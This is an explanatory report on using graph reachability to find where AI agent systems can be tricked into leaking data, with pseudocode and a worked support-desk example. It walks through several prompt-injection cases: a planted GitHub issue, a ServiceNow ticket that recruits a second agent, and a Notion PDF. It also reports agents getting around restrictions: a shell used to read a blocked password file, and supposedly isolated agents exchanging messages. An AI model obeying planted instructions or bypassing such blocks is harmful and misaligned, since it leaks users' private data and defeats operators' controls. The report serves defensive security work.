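# Reachability analysis for finding data exfiltration paths in AI agent systems

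## What the check looks for, and why one agent's tool list is not enough

Reachability analysis is a method from graph theory for finding which parts of a network can be reached from a given starting point. It has a narrow use in AI agent security, which is to find where an outsider could trick an agent into handing over confidential data. The method needs a diagram of the system, with a point for each agent, tool and data store and a line for each connection between them, and a procedure for following the lines. It doesn't require running the agents or predicting what a language model will do when it reads a hostile document.

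### Agents, tools and stores

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, read stores and message other agents. Given a task, it requests an action, receives the result and selects the next action until it determines that the task is finished. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a web fetch, a database query or an email sender. A store holds data that an agent can read later, such as a database, a shared folder or the agent's own memory. Stores can therefore carry text from one agent to another long after it was written.

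Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, which any connected agent can call. The code-hosting site GitHub provides one. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, this server connects the agent directly to GitHub's APIs and works on the user's own account, so the agent can open anything the user can.

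### Prompt injection

An attacker who cannot log in to any of this may still be able to write something an agent will read. Prompt injection is text, planted in content an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the form that matters here, the instructions arrive inside an email, a web page or a code repository. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this form "agent hijacking".

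The weakness comes from how language models take in text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page are joined into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The model can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from, so if a page contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the agent may well act on it.

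### The lethal trifecta

Following a stranger's instruction is not yet a data theft. For that, Willison argued, an agent needs three abilities together, and he called the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

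Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth sending, even if it obeys the attacker. If no outsider's text reaches the agent, the attacker can't give it orders. If the agent has no way to send data out, it might fetch the secret on command, but the attacker won't receive it. The main attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns much the same reasoning into a design rule.

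Removing one part of the trifecta works only if nothing else supplies it, and the ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. Willison notes that data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link the user clicks. An agent that loses its email sender but keeps its web fetch tool can therefore still leak data. An ordinary mailbox tool can supply all three parts by itself, since the inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the same tool sends mail. MCP makes such combinations common because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor sees the full set.

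### How often injection still works

This still matters because current models haven't stopped falling for planted instructions, though some have come close. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026: no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may be based on different sets of attacks, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

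Other models do far worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests whose newest model reports date from November 2026, includes prompt injection among its 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that builds agents on several models, some picked for price, may easily have one that uses a model near the high end of that range.

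Longer tasks give an attacker more places to hide text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, with instructions hidden in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The models range from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ones as old as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the average is a poor guide to any one deployment. On a subset of runs where 58.2% of attacks succeeded, separate classifier models meant to catch bad inputs lowered the rate only to about 44%. Stricter instructions in the prompt lowered it to 14.3%, but also reduced task completion unevenly.

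Gray Swan, working with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, ran a public competition in which people, rather than prepared test sets, attacked these models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can do and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. However, the scoring lowered the rates somewhat, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's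 final reply also concealed it.

Even a 0.5% success rate is riskier than it looks, because an attacker who can send one support ticket can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.005, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is a rough estimate, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated about linearly with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off.

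Google, whose models lead the tracker's prompt injection results, doesn't rely on the model alone either. In *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, it concedes that no detector catches every injection attempt, and describes fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open or pass information to. For the same reason, a reachability check assumes that an injection will eventually succeed and works out what the attacker could gain from it.

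### One agent with all three abilities

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published a working attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has private repositories (project folders on GitHub) and a public one, where anyone may file an issue. The attacker files an issue on the public repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces part of the text, which is written in nontechnical language. The issue praises the project, regrets that its author is not better known, and asks the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter to the project's own README.

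The planted issue has no effect until the owner makes an ordinary request for the agent to look at the open issues. In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus running in Claude Desktop listed the issues, read the planted one, pulled data from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked material included the existence of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

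The server had no bug for GitHub to fix. Every tool worked as intended, and Invariant Labs attributed the fault to how the whole agent system fits together. It called such a sequence a "toxic agent flow", which is where the term "toxic flow analysis" comes from. The company sells tools for detecting these flows, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but anyone can follow the steps in the published record.

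A careful reader could have seen the danger in this agent's tool list, even though the tools' names sound harmless and none refers to sending data. The same list lets the agent read issues, which contain strangers' text; read repositories, which contain private data; and open pull requests, which publish their contents.

### One agent recruiting another

Checking each agent's tool list separately works less well once agents can call on each other. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal support, including the tickets employees file when something breaks. Its Now Assist platform adds AI agents to that software. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the firm AppOmni, showed how a single ticket could make these agents act against the company using them.

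Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. The categorising agent reads incident tickets and summarises them. The record management agent can read, create and update records, including tickets. He then created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to fetch the description of a confidential ticket and copy it into this one before doing anything else. He added that an agent unable to do this itself could look for other agents that could.

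The attack ran when the administrator later asked for help with the planted ticket. By default, Now Assist groups agents deployed to the same channel into one team and makes each discoverable by the others. A background component, the Orchestrator, searches the team for an agent suited to each task. The agents worked with the administrator's rights, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, because the administrator had started the conversation. The confidential text ended up in the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to email record contents out of the system and to give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection was on throughout.

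Someone reviewing the categorising agent alone would probably have passed it. It reads tickets and writes summaries, and AppOmni's description of it includes no way of sending anything to an outsider. The record management agent looks more dangerous, but a reviewer would have to notice that updating an internal record can send data to an outsider, because the person who filed the ticket can read it. Neither tool list showed the connection between the two agents, which came from a default grouping that, as Costello remarks, many users never realise is there.

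When Costello reported this, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow has a point, since customers control the settings. Costello's attacks also depended on tools that run without human approval, and he recommends supervised execution for any tool that changes records or sends email. But if the product is working as designed, ServiceNow won't patch it, and the customer has to find the dangerous combination.

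### Nodes, edges and a walk

Finding an exfiltration path requires looking at connections as well as tool lists. Connections are usually represented as a graph, which consists of nodes (points) and edges (lines joining pairs of nodes). An edge can have a direction, drawn as an arrow. A path is a chain of edges leading from one node to another, and a node is reachable from a starting point if such a path exists.

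At a small support desk, for example, a triage agent sorts incoming tickets and can message a records agent, which can query a customer database.

```
triage agent  -->  records agent  -->  customer database
```

These arrows are access edges, which run from an agent to something it may call, read, write or message. The customer data travels the other way, from the database to the records agent and then, in a reply, to the triage agent. An arrow that points in the direction information moves is a flow edge. The same system can be drawn with either kind of edge, so readers need to know which kind a drawing uses.

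Breadth-first search is a standard procedure for finding everything reachable from a node. It visits every node one edge away from the start, then every node two edges away, and so on until it finds nothing new. Starting from the triage agent in the illustration, it reaches the records agent after one edge and the customer database after two, even though the database isn't on the triage agent's own tool list.

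The search records which nodes it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever between two agents that can message each other. It also records which node led it to each new one. Following those records back from the customer database gives the path the search took, and no other path is shorter because the search works outward one edge at a time. The work grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, so a computer can easily repeat the search from every agent in a large system.

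### The question, and what falls outside it

The check looks for any agent that both untrusted text and private data can reach, and whose output can get to a place where an attacker could read it. It flags the agent in the GitHub attack based on that agent's own tools. It flags ServiceNow's categorising agent only if the drawing includes the edge to the record management agent and someone has recognised that an attacker can read the ticket as well as write to it.

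An agent with no way of sending data out can pass this check and still follow an attacker's instructions to do other harm, such as destroying a database. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. In another, a coding agent inserts a backdoor into the software it was supposed to fix. Only 11 of the 56 attack scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues wrote aim to get data out. The other 45 include corrupting files, creating administrator accounts and poisoning software packages.

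Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks in simulated email, messaging and sales applications, and made the tasks hard with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra exfiltrated data in 4.3% of the relevant cases, and in 4.5% when it also had a policy on when to ask the user first. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14.1% and 8.8%, respectively. Because OpenAI built the tasks to provoke mistakes, these rates are a poor guide to how often leaks happen in ordinary use. But an agent can send the wrong file to the wrong customer if it has only private data and a way to send it out, and a check that also requires untrusted text will not flag that agent.

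## Drawing the graph and labelling its nodes

A reachability check can only follow connections that are in the graph, so most of the work is listing them. Pillar Security's *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph*, an entry in the security vendor's list of AI risks, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that can reach the HR database through a shared MCP server, a route nobody mapped when they built the agent.

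### Taking the inventory

The inventory begins with four lists:

- agents, including any that other agents can start and any background component that hands out tasks, like ServiceNow's Orchestrator;
- tools, with a separate entry for each function an MCP server offers;
- stores, including agents' memories and any session history that several agents share;
- message channels, including handoffs (where one agent passes a task to another) and default groupings that let agents find each other.

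Listing tools one by one can take a while. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) covers 195 working servers from the public registry. The median server offered eight tools, and the largest offered 300.

The next step is to record, for each pair, whether one item reads, writes, calls or messages the other. Each verb implies a direction for the data. A read moves data from the store to the agent, and a write moves it the other way. A message goes from sender to recipient. A tool call usually needs two arrows, because the arguments go out and the result comes back. Recording the verb as well as the arrow lets the analyst redraw the same inventory later with access edges.

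A system with four agents and six other nodes has 12 ordered pairs of agents and 24 pairs of an agent and a non-agent node, so the reviewer has 36 pairs to check. Most will have no connection, but that is still worth recording, because a blank cell could also mean that nobody checked.

Some connections need a label showing whose credentials they use. The ServiceNow attack worked because the agents had the administrator's rights, which an unlabelled line between two agents would not show. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta, 2026) proposes a standard record for this kind of detail, modelled on the bills of materials that list a software product's components. Its fields include tool permissions, memory, credential scope, approval gates, communication between agents and external actions.

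An approval gate belongs in the notes too, but it shouldn't remove the edge. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection on his weblog, includes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic was using the result to promote its own automatic approval system, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still go through.

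### Configuration files and tool listings

The quickest way to start the graph is to read the configuration files of the programs that run the agents. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of 9,200 MCP declarations from software projects, records which servers each project declares, in which files, with which launch commands and in which combinations. These details are enough to connect an agent to a server, but not to list the tools the server provides.

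Agent Scan, a scanner from the security company Snyk, gets the rest by connecting to each server and retrieving its tool descriptions. If the server runs locally, the scanner has to run the command in the configuration file, which is dangerous when the file came from a stranger. Agent Scan therefore asks for consent before starting each local server, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside a sandbox. If the user declines, the server doesn't start and its tools remain unknown. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, which some companies won't want.

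A tool listing gives each tool's name, its description and the format of its inputs. In the random draw from the registry, 2,759 of 2,766 tools had a description and none had a fatal error in its input format. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), listings do not vary between connections, so a scanner should get the same list as the agent. Servers on older versions of the protocol may still vary theirs.

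Tool listings contain much less information about security. A server can attach four optional hints to a tool, which indicate whether it is read-only, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explains these hints. By default, a client should assume that a tool with no hints can be destructive and can reach the outside world. Clients must also treat every hint as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied it. None of the hints marks a tool that can read private data, so the label for that part of the trifecta has to come from another source.

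Many servers don't supply the hints. In the random draw, 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, which left 58.8% of the tools without any hints. Even a hint that is present may carry no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) is a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the registry. The "destructive" hint was set on 65.8% of them but was meaningful for only 12.9%, because it doesn't apply to read-only tools.

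Prose descriptions are not much better for labelling tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines the descriptions of 1,856 tools and classes only 7% as security-aware. A description can also be wrong about what the code does, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises application builders not to trust descriptions by default. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording each tool's role as a source or a sink in a bill of materials for MCP servers. If servers shipped with such a record, much of the labelling would be done in advance, but somebody would still have to check the record against the code.

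### Source code

Source code can show connections that no configuration file lists. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that draws an agent application's graph by reading its code, without running it. In the paper's worked example, a research agent with a web search tool can hand a task to an operations agent with an email tool. The handoff appears in the code only as a setting on the research agent. Ordinary program analysis traces calls between functions, so it can easily miss this link.

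AgentFlow has rules for 143 of these constructs in five popular agent frameworks. It draws separate edges for control (which agent can invoke what) and for data. When one agent writes to shared memory and another reads from it, AgentFlow draws a path from the first agent through the memory to the second. It also draws every transfer the program permits, since nobody can predict which ones the model will choose.

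Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two simpler tools on 60 projects. AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agent-Wiz found 4 nodes and no edges, while Agentic Radar found 2.5 nodes and 2 edges and failed on 29 projects. Missing edges matter more than missing nodes because reachability analysis works by following edges. On a larger sample of 100 projects, Trusera, a commercial inventory tool, listed 3,615 components but no links between agents and their tools.

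A bigger graph can also contain more mistakes, so Wang and colleagues checked 100 of AgentFlow's warnings by hand. Each warning meant that text in a prompt could supposedly influence a sensitive tool. They judged 73 to be real. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 came from bad labels rather than bad edges. The path existed, but AgentFlow had mislabelled what the tool at the end could do. For example, it had treated read-only database queries as dangerous and calculators as able to run any code.

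Wang and colleagues also inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but had drawn no warning from AgentFlow, and found a real risk in nine. AgentFlow usually missed these risks because of custom wrappers around commands, or tools that the program attaches only while running. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which describes another code analyser, notes that plugins and remote MCP tools can also hide connections. AgentFlow handles only Python, and it excludes both finished products such as Claude Code and agents made in low-code builders. A company that buys its agents ready-made usually has no source code to analyse.

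### Runtime logs

Logs record what the agents did. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each record their model calls and tool calls in a separate log. Following one request from agent to agent requires joining those logs. If the join fails, the graph splits into five disconnected parts with no edges between agents.

Even a complete log has to be converted into a graph. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that raw traces rarely contain dependency edges, so its software reconstructs them by matching what one step produced with what a later step used. *ExecWeave* (2026) surveys several systems that turn logs into graphs, including one whose nodes cover agents, tasks, tools, data and people. It also distinguishes graphs built only from the agents' own logs from graphs that use separate evidence from the operating system. The distinction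 matters for security because a program that an agent starts through a shell can open a network connection that doesn't appear in the agent's log.

The main weakness of logs is that they cover only what has already happened. If the Records agent can email customers but never has, the log will not show that edge, and an attacker may be the first to use it. Logs are therefore much better for adding to a graph than for removing things from it. They can reveal edges missing from the design documents, but a month without traffic on an edge is not a reason to delete it.

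### Questioning an agent from outside

A reviewer who has no code, configuration or logs to read can still ask the agent what it can do. *Interrogators* (Samson, 2025), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, presents a program called Agent Interrogator that automates this. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes the work as a master's student's research paper. The program uses a language model (GPT-4.1 in the tests) to question the agent in two stages. It first asks about general abilities, such as handling email, and then tries to list the specific tools behind each one.

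Samson ran the program 20 times against each of three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent. The basic version had two tools, and the program found both in 19 runs. It found neither in the remaining run, which Samson attributed to a transient error. In the control version, which had no tools, the program never reported any.

The third version had extra Gmail tools from an MCP server, and the agent's own prompts did not document them. The program found the first nine tools in every run but found the later ones less reliably. It found one tool for removing a label in 75% of runs, another in 55%, and the tool for replying to an email in 45%. Missing the reply tool matters because it can send data out. Samson blamed the limit of five rounds of questioning that he had set for the tests.

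Repeating the interrogation helps. If runs were independent, at least one of five would find the reply tool with probability 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. Raising the limit is probably better, since the same low limit affects every run. The results come from a small test on one cooperative target, and a commercial agent may refuse to list its tools.

A more serious gap for systems of several agents is that *Agent Interrogator* doesn't question a tool that turns out to be another agent. Version 0.2.0 merges duplicate entries and gives each tool a stable identifier so that reviewers can compare runs, but questioning those agents is still on the project's list of wanted contributions. Until someone adds it, a reviewer has to interrogate each agent separately and find the links between them another way.

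In practice, the best inventory comes from combining these methods and keeping every edge that at least one of them shows. Someone can investigate and dismiss a false alarm, but nobody is alerted when the analysis misses a path because an edge is missing.

### Three labels, and a check at start-up

Once the nodes are in place, each one needs labels for the parts of the trifecta it supplies. Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, has a simple scheme for this. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* defines three labels, which correspond to a private source, an untrusted source and an outbound sink. A tool can carry any combination of them, or none. These rows come from Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, except for the last, which is the default:

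| Tool | Private | Untrusted | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | yes | no | no |
| Write a file | no | no | no |
| Fetch a web page | no | yes | yes |
| Post a GitHub comment | no | no | yes |
| Run a shell command | yes | no | yes |
| Any tool without an entry | yes | yes | yes |

Before Bernstein starts an agent, it combines the labels on all the agent's tools. If L(t) is the set of labels on tool t, an agent with tools t₁ to tₙ gets L(t₁) ∪ … ∪ L(tₙ). Bernstein does not start the agent if this set contains all three labels. For example, an agent with two ordinary tools, one that reads files and one that fetches web pages, has all three labels, so Bernstein blocks it. An agent that can fetch web pages and post comments has only two, so it starts.

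The check happens before the agent has read anything, so planted text can't influence the decision. Operators can set it to refuse, warn or do nothing, and the documentation recommends warnings while a team tries out unfamiliar tools. Of the 19 coding agents that Bernstein supports, 16 have all three labels by default, because they can read a repository, open web addresses and run commands such as "git push". The documentation tells operators to limit these agents with tool allowlists or restricted credentials.

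The default for unknown tools is the most useful part to copy. One plugin without an entry is enough to stop an agent from starting, so anyone who wants to use the plugin has to work out what it can do. With the opposite default, systems that nobody had examined would pass the check most easily.

However, people write the entries, and Bernstein doesn't check them against the tools' code. One of its documentation pages labels a tool for posting GitHub comments as outbound only, while another labels a similar tool as both private and outbound. An agent that can also fetch web pages would start under the first labelling, which gives it two of the three labels, but not under the second, which gives it all three. Bernstein prevents plugins from overriding a refusal, but that doesn't help if a wrong label keeps Bernstein from refusing.

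Bernstein's documentation lists two further limits. The check takes into account which tools an agent has but not the arguments it will pass to them, so it can't distinguish a comment on a public page from one on a private page. It also can't detect network access outside the declared tools. Operators have to block that access with a sandbox, and the documentation warns that "no external traffic" is true only of the deployment they configure.

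In a system of several agents, tool labels can also miss untrusted text that passes from one agent to another. In the table, writing a file has no label, and reading one is labelled only as private. If one agent copies a hostile web page into a shared folder and another agent reads it, the second agent has taken in an attacker's text even though none of its own tools is labelled untrusted. Finding this requires following the edge through the folder.

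### Tools that are hard to label

A web fetch is outbound as well as untrusted, because the address it requests can contain data. Restricting which addresses a tool can fetch doesn't always close this route. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had let Claude's fetch tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but Ayush Paul found that it would also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site with a link for every letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by choosing links. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links, but a reviewer who had dropped the outbound label because of the original restriction would have been wrong.

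Search tools need the same two labels. In a 2025 demonstration against the note-taking product Notion, a PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to put client data into a web address and submit that address as a search query. Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as queries, so submitting this one sent the data to the attacker's server.

A shell lets an agent run almost any command on a machine. Bernstein labels it private and outbound but not untrusted, which seems too generous. With network access, an agent can use a shell to download a page that a stranger wrote. Even without network access, it can print a hostile file that arrived with a software package. An agent can also use a shell to get around restrictions on its other tools. In an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening a file of passwords,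 so the agent set out to print the file with a shell command instead. The safe rule is to give a shell all three labels and remove one only when something outside the agent enforces the limit, such as a sandbox with no network connection.

Whether a comment tool is outbound depends on who can read the page. A comment on a public page is outbound. A comment on a private page that only employees can open is not, but the page is then a store, because another agent may read the comment later. If the tool can post to both kinds of page, the graph can have a separate node for each, provided that the tool's credentials keep them apart. If the agent can choose the page freely, an attacker can choose it too, so the tool should stay labelled as outbound.

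It is sometimes hard to identify who can read what a tool sends. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted on an attacker's server, and displaying one sent that server a request with data in its URL. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to approved domains, including Anthropic's own file service. PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there with the attacker's account key, so that the attacker could download them. A tool should therefore keep its outbound label until someone can name everyone who might receive what goes into it, including through automatic requests.

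Labels can also go wrong when the output of one step feeds the next. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes work by Elad Meged of the security company Novee. A bot reads a proposed code change, takes shell commands from the change's description, gets them approved and posts the output in the public thread. Each command may do nothing but read data, so it looks safe to approve. Meged used this method to obtain secrets from Anthropic's own pipeline. The remedy is to draw an edge in the graph from the command's output to the thread and put the outbound label on the thread.

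### Channels nobody declared

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure. A graph of the intended design would have had no edges between those agents, so a search for paths between them would have found none.

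The inventory should therefore include shared infrastructure that people rarely think of as a message channel, such as package repositories, caches, temporary folders and log directories. If two agents can use the same one, the reviewer should check whether either can leave something there that the other can see. If this is unknown, the reviewer should add the edge, for the same reason that an unknown tool gets all three labels.

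### The support desk

The rest of the report uses a larger version of the support desk from the previous section as its example. It has four agents. Triage sorts incoming tickets and writes notes on them, Records reads the notes and looks up customer details, Notifier sends replies by email, and Web looks things up on the internet. In this version, Triage and Records share a notes store, and Triage doesn't message Records directly.

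These are the flow edges:

```
inbox --> Triage --> notes --> Records --> Notifier --> mail

customer database --> Records
handbook          --> Records
handbook          --> Web
web               --> Web
Web               --> web
```

The graph has ten nodes and ten edges. Capitalized "Web" is the agent, and lowercase "web" is the public internet. The drawing merges each tool with what it gives access to, so "web" also stands for the fetch tool, and "mail" stands for the email sender. The last two edges form a pair because a fetch sends an address out and brings a page back.

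The inbox and the web are untrusted sources, since strangers can write to both. The customer database is the only private source. Mail and the web are outbound sinks. The Records and Web agents can read the staff handbook, but no agent can change it. The handbook has no labels, on the assumption that only staff edit it and that it contains nothing confidential.

The notes store has no labels either, although an attacker's words could easily end up there. Labels mark where private data or hostile text enters the system and where data leaves it. Inbox text reaches the notes only through Triage, so the walk can find that route by following the edges.

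Combining the labels on the nodes next to each agent gives the following result:

| Agent | Receives from | Sends to | Labels it holds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | inbox | notes | untrusted |
| Records | notes, customer database, handbook | Notifier | private |
| Notifier | Records | mail | outbound |
| Web | web, handbook | web | untrusted, outbound |

No agent directly holds all three labels. A start-up check like Bernstein's, applied to each agent separately, would let all four run.

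The inbox in this illustration contains only new tickets with nothing confidential in them, so the customer database is the only thing to steal. A real inbox would often need the private label as well, because customers put addresses, account numbers and complaints about their health into tickets.

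## Running the walk for each agent

None of the support desk's four agents holds all three abilities on its own tool list. The walk applies a wider test, which counts abilities that reach an agent through other agents and stores. It flags an agent when three things are true:

- some untrusted source has a path to the agent;
- some private source has a path to the agent;
- the agent has a path to some outbound sink.

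All three paths follow flow edges in the direction of the arrows and can be any length. Bernstein's start-up check covers only the case where every path is one edge long.

### The algorithm

The program runs two breadth-first searches from each agent. The first follows flow edges backward to find everything that can reach the agent, and the second follows them forward to find everywhere the agent's output can go.

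```
search(start, neighbours):
    parent = {start: none}
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        node = first item taken from queue
        for each next in neighbours[node]:
            if next is not in parent:
                parent[next] = node
                add next to the end of queue
    return parent

for each agent:
    back    = search(agent, incoming)
    forward = search(agent, outgoing)
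    if back contains an untrusted source
       and back contains a private source
       and forward contains an outbound sink:
        flag agent
        print the paths to those three nodes
```

For each node, `incoming` lists the nodes with an arrow into it, and `outgoing` lists the nodes it points to. The `parent` table records which nodes the search has visited and which node led to each. The program uses this table to print a witness path.

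Starting from Records, for example, the backward search finds the notes store, then Triage, then the inbox. Following the parents back from the inbox gives inbox, Triage, notes, Records, which is already the order the text travels. Doing the same on the forward side gives mail, Notifier, Records, so the program has to reverse that part before printing it.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to find faults in agent workflows. Its graphs show which step can follow which. The paper leaves prompt injection out of scope, so its program doesn't look for the trifecta, but it prints a witness path for each fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The program prints the route from the start of the workflow to the draft step, where the work stops. A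 developer can check a route like that against the real system one edge at a time, which is much harder with only a warning.

### The support desk without a depth limit

Running the algorithm on the support desk illustration, with no limit on how far the walk can go, gives these results:

| Agent | Backward walk reaches | Forward walk reaches | Missing | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | inbox | notes, Records, Notifier, mail | private source | no |
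| Records | notes, Triage, inbox, customer database, handbook | Notifier, mail | nothing | yes |
| Notifier | Records, notes, Triage, inbox, customer database, handbook | mail | nothing | yes |
| Web | web, handbook | web | private source | no |

The witness for Records has two routes in and one route out:

```
inbox --> Triage --> notes --> Records --> Notifier --> mail
                                  ^
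                                  |
                          customer database
```

An attack along this path would start with a stranger filing a ticket that asks for another customer's details. Each agent then does roughly what it was built to do. Triage copies the request into its notes. Records reads the notes, looks up the customer and passes the details to Notifier, which emails them to the stranger.

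*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, uses a similar attack as its running example. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it to an agent with the privileges to write code or send email. Each step can look valid on its own. *SafeFlow* (2026) calls a case "cross-agent" when the link between source and sink is visible only in the combined messages, delegated tasks and tool calls. The walk combines these before the system runs, using the messages and calls that could occur, whereas *SafeFlow* uses the ones that actually occur at runtime.

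The check doesn't flag Triage, even though it is on the witness path, because hostile text enters the system there but private data never reaches it. A flag marks an agent that combines all three abilities, which may be several steps from where the attack begins. Notifier is flagged even though its only tool sends email, because everything it sends comes from Records. The two flags share one path, so a reviewer should treat them as one problem.

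The analysis does not flag the Web agent because the agent's backward walk stops at the handbook, which no agent can write to. A walk that ignored the direction of the arrows would continue from the handbook to Records and the customer database.

The search stores one parent for each node, so it prints one shortest path to each source or sink. Other paths may exist, and a larger graph can have far too many to list.

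### Three searches instead of two per agent

A single search takes O(V + E) time, where V is the number of nodes and E is the number of edges. Two searches from one agent also take O(V + E) time, so repeating them for A agents takes O(A(V + E)) time.

Much of that work is repetition, because searches from neighbouring agents cover the same ground. The quicker method starts from the labelled nodes. An agent's backward walk reaches a source exactly when a forward walk from that source reaches the agent, so the following procedure flags the same agents:

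```
U = everything reachable forward from any untrusted source
P = everything reachable forward from any private source
S = everything that can reach an outbound sink
flagged = agents that are in U and P and S
```

Each line that builds a set runs one search, starting with all the relevant sources or sinks in the queue. However many agents there are, this takes three searches, or O(V + E) time in total. Xavier and colleagues use the same method to find workflow steps that can never finish, searching backward from all of the workflow's exits at once.

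In the illustration, U contains eight nodes, all except the customer database and the handbook. P contains the customer database, Records, Notifier and mail. S contains all ten nodes. Records, Notifier and mail are in all three sets, and since mail isn't an agent, the flagged agents are Records and Notifier, as before.

The saving makes no practical difference in a graph this small. The largest graph Xavier and colleagues generated for timing had 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges, and their six structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on it. If 1,000 of those nodes were agents, two searches from each would take up to 2 × 1,000 × 15,713 steps, or about 31 million, while the three searches would take at most about 47,000. A computer can run even 31 million steps quickly, so the faster version is mainly useful when the check has to run after every configuration change.

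This approach loses some detail because each search records a route from the nearest source only. If Records could read three confidential databases, the printed witness would include just one of them. The obvious compromise is to use the three searches to find the flagged agents, then run the slower backward walk from those agents alone to list every source that can reach them.

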